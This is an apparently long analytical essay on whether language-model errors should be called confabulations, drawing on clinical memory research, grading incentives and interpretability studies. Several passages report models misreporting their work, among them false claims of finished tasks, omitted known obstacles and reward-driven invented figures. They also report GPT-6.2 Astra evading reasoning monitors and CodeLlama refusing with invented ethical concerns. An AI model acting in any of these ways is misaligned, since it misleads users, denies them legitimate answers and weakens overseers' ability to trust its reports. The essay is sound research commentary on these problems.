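Moscovitch distinguishes two ways of remembering. "Where is Paris?" brings the answer to mind directly, while "When were you last in Paris?" usually requires a search, in which a person works out roughly when it must have been, finds a possible memory and checks it against other things they know. In his account, confabulation occurs when a faulty search produces a wrong memory and the person fails to check it. If the search produces nothing, the patient doesn't answer, which is the most common error.

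He tested the account by asking participants to describe an event from their own lives in response to cue words such as "letter", and a historical event from before their birth in response to cue words such as "battle". Both tasks require a search of memory. Four confabulating patients took part, along with other patients with amnesia and healthy adults. One of the four could not respond to any cue, and she also confabulated least in daily life. The other three confabulated on half the trials to which they responded. One said of Queen Victoria that "one day she didn't want to go to school", and that this was why Canada had a holiday named after her. Another, given the word "assassination", described a contest in which Goliath died by accident while he and David compared a rifle with a slingshot.

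Neither patient could have taken these stories from earlier in life, so confusion between past and present does not explain them very well. The study was small, and the group sizes in the chapter's text and table do not match, so its averages are only a rough guide. Nahum and colleagues cite later support, including a study in which confabulating patients got more details wrong when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories.

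Schnider and colleagues found that patients who produced more wrong words in the list test also recalled more of the right ones after a delay, with a correlation of 0.76. They suggest that searching a poor memory more widely brings up more wrong words as well as more right ones, which would mean that some confabulation comes from trying harder to remember.

The account may also explain why so few patients answered the fake questions. In informal tests, one of Moscovitch's patients correctly located familiar landmarks in Toronto and said he didn't know unfamiliar ones, but confabulated about places he recognised without knowing well. A search of memory can find something related to a partly known place, but there is almost nothing to find for "Princess Lolita". One patient is too few to establish this, but the case suggests that a complete gap in memory may be less likely to produce a confabulation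 than a partial one.

A weakness of the account is that it can fit a wide range of results, because search and checking can fail separately. One confabulating patient recalled the right items normally but was poor at recognising them, the reverse of the usual pattern. Moscovitch explains this by supposing that the patient's search was intact and only the checking had failed, but he concedes that he arrived at this explanation after the fact.

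### Confabulated reasons

Philosophers and psychologists also say that healthy people confabulate when they sincerely give reasons for their conduct that are not based on knowledge of its actual causes. The idea owes much to research on split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Gazzaniga and LeDoux describe a patient, P.S., who saw a chicken claw on the right of a screen and a snow scene on the left. Only the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received the image of the claw, and only the right half received the snow scene. He then chose related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the researchers asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow scene had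 presumably led him to choose the shovel, but he did not mention it.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people without brain damage do much the same. They asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. The shoppers may still have described their impressions honestly. If the last pair they examined seemed softer, they could truthfully say so without knowing what had caused that impression.

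In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness". Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen was not wearing any.

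Such a reason cannot have produced the original choice. The participants may partly have been describing the face in front of them, a natural response to the question. But the researchers found no difference in emotion, specificity or certainty between explanations of swapped and genuine choices, so a listener could not have used these qualities to pick out the explanations that had to be wrong.

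These cases involve no amnesia, and the reasons people give can be true. A shopper who said they chose the stockings on the right because those were nearest might have been correct by luck. The philosopher William Hirstein's definition of confabulation in *Brain Fiction* (2005) therefore covers true claims as well as false ones. He says a person confabulates when they confidently make a poorly grounded claim and don't know that it is poorly grounded, but should.

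### A checklist

The table sets out what each definition requires. The narrow column follows clinical usage, and the broad column follows the research on reasons.

| Feature | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the account | Usually the person's own past, present or plans, sometimes general knowledge | The reasons for the person's own choices or conduct; for Hirstein, anything |
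| False | Yes | Not necessarily, but without adequate grounds |
| Intent to deceive | No | No |
| Person recognises the fault | No | No |
| Amnesia or brain damage | Required by Berlyne, but not by Dalla Barba and La Corte | Not required |
| Comes in answer to a question | Only if provoked | Usually |
| Wish to fill a gap | Not required | Not required |

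## The argument that language-model errors are confabulations

The case for calling an LLM's false statements confabulations usually runs as follows:

1. A hallucination is a failure of perception.
2. An LLM that handles only text perceives nothing.
3. A confabulation is a plausible falsehood that someone produces where information is missing, without intending to deceive.
4. The false statements of LLMs fit that description.

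The conclusion is that "confabulation" is a better word than "hallucination" for language-model errors. The argument has two independent halves. The claims about perception count against "hallucination" but do not support any particular replacement. The claims about confabulation could be true even if "hallucination" were also acceptable.

### Earlier versions

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu made a similar argument before De Boer and her co-authors did. In April 2023 they wrote in the science magazine Undark that "confabulation" was a more apt psychiatric term than "hallucination", because a chatbot's falsehoods cover gaps in its training data, which cannot include every situation. They still had a reservation about both words, because in medicine both refer to the results of a malfunction, and an LLM that invents a reference may be working exactly as its developers built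 it to.

Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, made the argument in a letter to JAMA Internal Medicine that August. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, he described confabulations as "usually logically generated semantic statements" and gave citations of nonexistent references as an example. Thornton also thought that "hallucination" stigmatises people who have hallucinations. Teva Brender, the physician whose article he was answering, agreed that the word should be dropped for that reason. Stigma may be a good reason to avoid "hallucination", but it is irrelevant to whether an LLM's errors resemble confabulation. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, which can cause confabulation, could make a similar complaint about that word.

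Smith and colleagues published a longer version in November 2023. LLMs have no sensory experiences, they argue, and so cannot mistake such experiences for reality. They set out the merits of each word in a table, which comes to this:

| Word | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | People commonly understand it; it conveys that the model creates something | It suggests sensory perception; it implies consciousness |
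| Confabulation | It describes how LLMs generate text from patterns and context; it does not imply consciousness | Fewer people understand it; it is less evocative |

The only objections to "confabulation" in the table are about how familiar and vivid the word is. The table has no entry for belief, memory or intent, the parts of the clinical definition that an LLM is least likely to meet.

Smith and colleagues also liken an LLM to the brain's left hemisphere working alone, and a person who checks its output to the missing right hemisphere. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, after which, they say, the left predominates and tends to be literal and overly optimistic about its own abilities. This picture fits the split-brain patient P.S., whose left hemisphere explained a choice it had not made, quite well, but it fits patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, whose illness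 comes from a vitamin deficiency, less well. The advice that a person should check what an LLM produces in medical work is sound without the analogy.

Their explanation of the errors themselves is weaker. They attribute the errors to randomness in how LLMs produce text, but software that always picked the most probable word would still produce a false reference whenever a false one was the most probable.

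*Borrowing Carefully* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter in *NEJM AI*, is one of the latest versions of this argument before the article by de Boer and her co-authors. It argues that "hallucination" "mislocates the error in the perceptual domain", and it separates ordinary from delusional confabulation. Patients defend delusions more than confabulations, so one way to apply this distinction to a chatbot is to see how it responds when a doctor questions a false reference. The chatbot may withdraw the reference, or it may invent more details to support it, which may leave the doctor more convinced. Withdrawal is not a reliable sign of error, however, because chatbots sometimes withdraw true statements when a user objects.

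### Does a text-only model perceive anything?

Smith and colleagues use "perception" in the experiential sense. If a hallucination is a sensory experience and software has none, then no LLM hallucinates. This reasoning is valid, but de Boer and her co-authors cannot rely on it, because it applies equally to Whisper, whose errors they liken to hallucination. They need a functional sense of perception, such as taking in a signal and reporting what it contains.

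In the functional sense, an LLM has something to perceive whenever the prompt contains the answer. If a hospital letter gives a dose as 5 mg and a chatbot's summary gives it as 50 mg, the model received the right number and produced a different one, much as Whisper receives one sentence and transcribes another.

Defenders of the argument could reply that text is not a sensory signal. Whisper has to work out from sound which words someone spoke, whereas a chatbot receives the words themselves, so perception has no uncertainty to resolve. The difference is real but mostly concerns how hard the input is to interpret. A person can still misread a clearly printed page, for example by reading "5" as "50".

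The wrong dose is still closer to an illusion than to a hallucination, because there was a real number on the page. The philosophical article *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* compares the difference between confabulating and misremembering to the difference between hallucination and illusion. On that comparison, someone who reads the letter correctly and later reports the wrong dose has probably misremembered it, while someone who reports a drug that the letter never mentioned may have confabulated. The comparison also suggests that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are less opposed than the argument implies, because both refer to content with no proper source, whether in perception or in memory.

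The claim that LLMs perceive nothing also doesn't fit every chatbot, since many now accept images and sound. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on models now more than a year old, describes a test with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. OpenAI removed all the charts and asked the models the questions anyway. It classed 87% of the responses from its o3 model as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

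When a model gives values from a missing chart, it describes something visual without a stimulus. This fits the clinical definition of hallucination, except that there is no experience. The error also resembles the blind patients' descriptions of an absent visitor, which Moscovitch counts as confabulation. OpenAI writes that earlier models would "hallucinate" answers in such cases, but it reports the results under the heading of deception. All three terms partly fit, so the lack of sensory input does not by itself favour "confabulation".

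### Does confabulation require a believer?

*Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, describes one patient as reporting "what he believes to be the case". If confabulation requires belief, an LLM can confabulate only if it can believe things. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) accepts this requirement for patients and therefore attributes only "a structural analog of confabulation" to LLMs.

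*Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) goes further. It describes giving LLMs prompts that referred to a nonexistent section. The models tried to follow the instructions, and the paper suggests that they "may honestly believe that such a section exists". It compares the prompt to a question that provokes confabulation in a patient. A simpler explanation, which does not require a belief, is that an instruction to consult a section usually comes with the section in ordinary text, so a probable continuation goes along with the instruction.

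Belief may not require consciousness. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to assert it, reason from it and act on it, and software could in principle meet that standard. But a language model often fails to meet it when it makes the errors at issue. In an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, researchers asked an LLM for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein, and sometimes gave a different mutant, KRAS G12D. A model that gives incompatible answers to the same question can hardly be said to believe either of them. Yet wrong answers that vary arbitrarily in this way are the ones the paper calls confabulations.

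Human confabulators can also be inconsistent, and some drop a story as soon as someone corrects it. But they usually seem convinced while telling it, and nobody knows of a corresponding state in an LLM.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, on the blog Skywritings (2025), defends the word "confabulation" on different grounds. He sets aside the memory errors described in neurology and points to Capgras syndrome, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and Cotard syndrome, in which a person may believe that they are dead. He stresses that these patients feel something and can become aggressive when confronted, whereas developers have trained chatbots to admit error at once and apologise.

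This version avoids the question of what an LLM remembers, but it makes the problem of experience worse. A common explanation of Capgras syndrome is that the belief starts when a familiar face no longer feels familiar. A text predictor has no obvious equivalent of that experience.

In his reply to Thornton, Brender raised the related objection that defining the word by the absence of an "intention of deceit" "arguably anthropomorphizes" the software. People do not usually describe a broken thermometer as giving the wrong temperature without intent to deceive, because the phrase is informative only about a speaker who might have lied. Applying it to an LLM therefore treats the LLM as such a speaker, even though denying that something has an intention does not literally attribute one to it.

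Defenders of the argument can answer these objections by weakening the requirement that the speaker does not recognise the account as false. They could require only that the speaker gives no sign of doubt. Anyone can check this from the text, and the invented Schleider reference meets the requirement. However, a skilled liar also gives no sign of doubt, so the weaker requirement no longer separates confabulation from lying.

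### Does it require a past of one's own?

According to News-Medical, de Boer and her co-authors accept that LLMs have no autobiographical memory, the memory of events in one's own life. That would rule out confabulation under Berlyne's definition, which requires amnesia.

*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* quotes two wider clinical definitions. Talland, an early writer on the subject, called a confabulation a "false verbal statement about facts", and Berrios more recently included false narratives about the "world or self". An invented reference fits both definitions because it is a false statement about the world. The definitions describe human patients and were not devised to accommodate AI. Moscovitch's patients told false stories about Queen Victoria and Goliath, who were not part of their own lives.

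Under the wider definition, the best-supported theory of human confabulation no longer applies. Schnider's theory explains how old memories come to seem current, but a reference to an article that nobody wrote is not an old memory. Only the outputs are still alike, so clinical findings about what causes patients' errors may be of little help in explaining the LLM's.

Software agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, come closer to having a past. OpenAI reports that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had finished tasks when it had not, or "fabricate[d] prior experiences". An agent that reports running a test it never ran gives a false account of its own recent history, which is the traditional subject of confabulation. But the record of what an agent did is often still part of its input, and in those cases the agent has no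 memory gap like that of a patient with amnesia.

Models also give false accounts of their reasons. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tested LLMs on how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Many models of the time got it wrong and defended their answers with persuasive explanations, some of which included nonsensical calculations. Command R+ often appealed to ideas about gender identity, and a version of CodeLlama refused to answer, citing invented ethical concerns such as privacy.

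The paper calls these explanations confabulations, and they resemble HW's adoption story and the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings. But the question about Alice contained everything a model needed to answer it. If any information was missing, it was about how the model had arrived at its answer. The description "a falsehood produced where information is missing" therefore fits the bad explanation better than the bad answer it supported.

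### "Without intent to deceive"

If LLMs cannot intend anything, none of their errors are intended to deceive, so this part of the definition excludes none of them. If LLMs can have intentions, someone has to check each type of error for intent to deceive, and recent work on agents suggests that checking is worthwhile.

OpenAI defines deception as a response that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". The definition does not mention intent. The company's explanation is that models may learn during training to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty, because success brings a high reward. To counter this, it gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting as much. The results for 2025 models were:

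| Test | o3, responses classed as deceptive | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

These rates fell substantially when OpenAI changed what it rewarded, which suggests the errors did not come only from gaps in what the model had learned.

The problem persisted in later models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays a summary from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to that summary, the models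 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit "known obstacles".

The word "known" matters here. An agent that has received an error message about a missing file has the relevant information in its input. Suppose a user asks for a sales report based on a file that is not there. The same agent could go wrong in at least three ways:

| What the agent reports | What its reasoning and record contain | Type of error |
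|---|---|---|
| "The report is ready", with nothing about the file | The error message | Omission |
| "Sales were $48,200" | The error message, and a remark that the user or grader will expect a figure | Reward-driven misreporting |
| "Sales were $48,200" | No sign that the file failed to load | Possibly confabulation |

A response can leave something out without saying anything false. The report may really be ready, and every figure in it may be correct. Confabulation requires a false account, so an omission alone is not confabulation, however misleading it is.

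The two invented sales figures are harder to tell apart because the user sees the same sentence in both cases. They differ in whether the agent's own reasoning contradicts the figure. Even when it does, reward-driven misreporting does not have to involve a plan to deceive. Training may have made a confident figure more probable simply because graders preferred it, much as natural selection gave harmless hoverflies the stripes of a wasp. Such misreporting still differs from what patients like C do, because C had no correct account available when he spoke.

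Reading a model's reasoning helps with this distinction only if the reasoning accurately records what produced the answer. That may be getting less likely. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Some computer scientists' definitions blur this boundary. *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2024) mentions a proposal to define confabulation as a mismatch between how confident a model's answer is and what its internal state indicates about the truth. A person who confidently claimed something they privately doubted would be closer to bluffing than to confabulating.

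### Four hard cases

The argument treats the false statements of LLMs as a single class. Four common types of error give different results when each has to meet the description of a confabulation:

| Error | Was the information missing? | Did the model invent the falsehood? | Does the description fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented citation | Probably | Yes | Yes, if belief is not required |
| An answer to a question with a false premise | Yes, as there is nothing to know | Only the details it adds | Partly |
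| A popular misconception | No, the training text supplied the falsehood | No | No |
| A summary that contradicts its source | No | Yes | No |

Thornton's example of an invented citation is the best one for his side. Every part of the Schleider reference is plausible, nothing suggests an intention to mislead, and the model very likely had no such article to draw on. Whether knowledge is really absent in such cases is a separate empirical question.

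The same process can also produce a real reference by luck. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues for this reason that the definition of confabulation should not require falsity, and *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also holds that confabulations can be accurate. If they are right, some of the 141 references that Linardon and colleagues traced could be confabulations too, and checking whether references exist would not be enough to count confabulations.

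Schnider and colleagues asked patients about Princess Lolita, a close parallel to asking an LLM a question with a false premise. If an LLM gives her dates and her husband's name, those details fit the description of confabulation well, since no information about her exists. But most of the patients did not answer any questions of this kind. AbstentionBench tests LLMs on questions that include unanswerable and badly posed ones. Of the questions the models should have declined, gpt-5-thinking declined only 53% and o3 declined 44%. The two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that LLMs often answer in a situation where patients with amnesia seldom do.

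A model may also accept a false premise without adding anything. Reuters' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) describes tests in which errors in realistic discharge notes misled 20 LLMs more easily than errors in social media conversations did. A model that bases bad advice on a false note is faithful to its input. The closest human case is a doctor who trusts a colleague's mistaken letter, and nobody would say the doctor had confabulated.

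Much the same is true of popular misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. An LLM that repeats this learned it from text that people wrote. The claim is false, plausible and made without intent to deceive, so it is excluded only because confabulation requires missing information. Without that requirement, anyone misinformed about anything would be confabulating. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* explicitly distinguishes such errors from confabulation. However, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the term for errors that persist no matter how one asks, which would seem to include firmly learned misconceptions.

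The argument is weakest for the summary that changes 5 mg to 50 mg, because the correct dose was in the prompt and the model changed it. "Confabulation" does not fit this error. The functional sense of "hallucination" that de Boer and her co-authors need for Whisper fits it at least as well as it fits a speech recogniser that gets a number wrong. A clinician would probably call the same mistake by a colleague a misreading.

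## Whether language models err because knowledge is missing

The comparison with confabulation implies that LLMs' false statements fill gaps in knowledge. If so, errors should be most common where a model lacks the information it needs, and nothing should stop it from answering anyway. Both predictions are partly right, but a failure to retrieve and check information explains the most recent evidence better than missing information does.

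### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. A model can learn spelling from a sample of text, since the same words keep coming back, but it cannot learn a date that the sample does not contain. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. Take a list in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. Any language model can sort this list if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They show that

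$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the list that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Each person has 364 false birthdays and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model sorts 10% of the list wrongly, at least 0.20 − 0.005, or about 19%, of what it produces is false, provided that $\delta$ is close to zero.

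A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. Pretraining pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration, which keeps $\delta$ small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because people who write about birthdays usually give the date.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text. Suppose the text has 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern someone new. For a new person the model can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365, so the error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%. The minimum guaranteed by the exact theorem is lower, because the theorem subtracts terms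 that shrink as the training text grows. With 100 million examples, that minimum is about 18%.

The facts that appear once are therefore not necessarily the ones a model gets wrong, since it could memorise all 200. Their number indicates how many other facts never appeared. In the simplest version of the argument, the errors fall on those unseen facts, which is about as close as the mathematics could come to the idea that models err because knowledge is missing.

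The result covers only pretrained models, which developers have not yet trained to answer users. It also depends on what counts as a fact. In Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the argument (2024), a fact is anything that the source of the training text can contain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this definition leaves out truth in the ordinary sense. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

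Language models sometimes make errors when no fact is missing, as when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues suggest the cause is that the model receives the word as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two models had similar training text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, R1 answered correctly because of its method.

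### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

The proof shows that gaps cause errors, but not how many of a current model's errors come from gaps. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 LLMs using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage: two about where Oasis first played, and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

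GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% even when they could first generate a stretch of reasoning. Rare facts were the hardest to recall, although the models had stored nearly all of them. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are:

| | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
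|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled at once, of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Reversing a question also made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the others, so models could often pick out an answer they failed to produce. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but not recalled, but at most 20% of those it had not stored. This difference is good evidence that the models did contain the facts counted as stored.

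However, the test for recall was stricter than the test for storage. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model was usually right on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it was usually right on all four questions, so a model that answered three of the four correctly was counted as failing. Wikipedia is also a favourable source for finding stored facts, since developers are likely to include it in the training text. A model may well have stored nothing from a little-cited article, and smaller models may lack many facts. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts tested, and the largest had failed to store 23%.

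When knowledge seems to be missing from a larger model, then, the model has often stored it but failed to retrieve it. Such models can still be compared with confabulating patients, because some of Schnider's patients had also stored what they saw. These retrieval failures fit Moscovitch's account of confabulation as a failed search better than the older idea of gap-filling. Either missing knowledge or failed retrieval could explain the high rate of untraceable references that Linardon and colleagues found for less-studied disorders, since a small literature could leave a model with few stored references or with references that are hard to recall.

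Calderon and colleagues compare such failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is limited because a person in that state can usually tell that the word has not come and says so, while an LLM often gives a different answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Missing information does not explain why a model answers, because it could reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute the answer partly to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

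$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

and the expected score for abstaining is 0. Guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, so even that is better than admitting ignorance.

With a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer, the expected score for a guess is $p - (1-p)L$. This is higher than the score of 0 for abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. The table gives the expected score for a guess.

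| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Confidence needed for a guess to pay | Above 0% | Above 50% | Above 75% | Above 90% |

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets four of them right. The guessing model scores higher, 64 to 60, if wrong answers carry no penalty, but lower, 28 to 60, if each wrong answer loses a point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

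Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

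The paper proposes stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. In an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues report that under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

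That result suggests that the habit of guessing is hard to undo with an instruction, but it does not show that grading created the habit. The link is plausible, because developers choose data and training methods partly by the scores they produce, and false claims about impossible tasks became much rarer after OpenAI rewarded admissions of failure. If the link is real, it counts somewhat against the comparison with confabulation. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, and these students know their answers are doubtful, whereas patients who confabulate usually do not know that theirs are.

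### How often current models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, uses a penalty of 1, so its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy shows that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which leaves about 9% that it answered partially or not at all.

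The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, it works out at about 57%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%.

The most accurate models had higher rates earlier in the year. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and net score, and are approximate because of rounding.

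| Date in 2026 | Most accurate model | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Autumn | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The December figures come from a version of the test that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, after removing questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so the improvement since the spring is probably larger than it looks.

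In the spring, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, but Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher net score, 33, because Gemini made fewer errors. The choice of score can decide which model comes first, much as Kalai and colleagues argue. A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question, without being much use. In the autumn, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 1%.

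The Gemini 4 models abstain nearly every time they lack a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing stops a language model from answering. Claude Fable 5.2 also abstains, though less reliably.

### A signal that a name is familiar

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) identified part of the mechanism that does the stopping in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "unfamiliar name". They traced how features influence one another in a simplified copy of the network, then strengthened or weakened those features in the original to see whether its output changed.

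When the model continued a text that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone with that name, but the next words had to name a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no such sports figure, because further training had given it a way to decline.

In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group so that the model answers. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate the "known" features, so the model declines to answer.

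The interventions mostly agreed with this account:

| Question about | Change to the network | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen the "known answer" features | The model names an apparently random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Weaken the "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Strengthen the "unknown name" features | No refusal, contrary to what the researchers expected |
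| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken the "known answer" features | The model eventually declines to answer |

The last row concerns an error that the model made without any interference. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiarity features, and this was apparently enough to suppress the refusal.

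Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features much more than those features normally vary, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An earlier study of other models makes the finding more credible. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one feature active mainly for known names and another active mainly for unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", with an extra "o", and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

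Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's influence made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature instead made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer a question about. Across all 100 questions, however, this change reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

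The features also affect recall. Later parts of the network retrieve a fact by drawing information from the name's position in the text. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced how much they drew, even for names the model could otherwise answer questions about. A false signal of unfamiliarity could therefore prevent recall as well as cause a refusal, though nobody has shown that it accounts for the failures Calderon and colleagues measured.

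### A gap or a failed check?

The Karpathy error happened because the model both failed to retrieve a real paper of his and failed to decline to answer, as it had done for Batson. The replies differed because of how familiar each name was, so the Karpathy error is closer to a checking failure than to a simple gap in knowledge. There may be no gap at all, since the model could have stored one of Karpathy's papers and failed to recall it.

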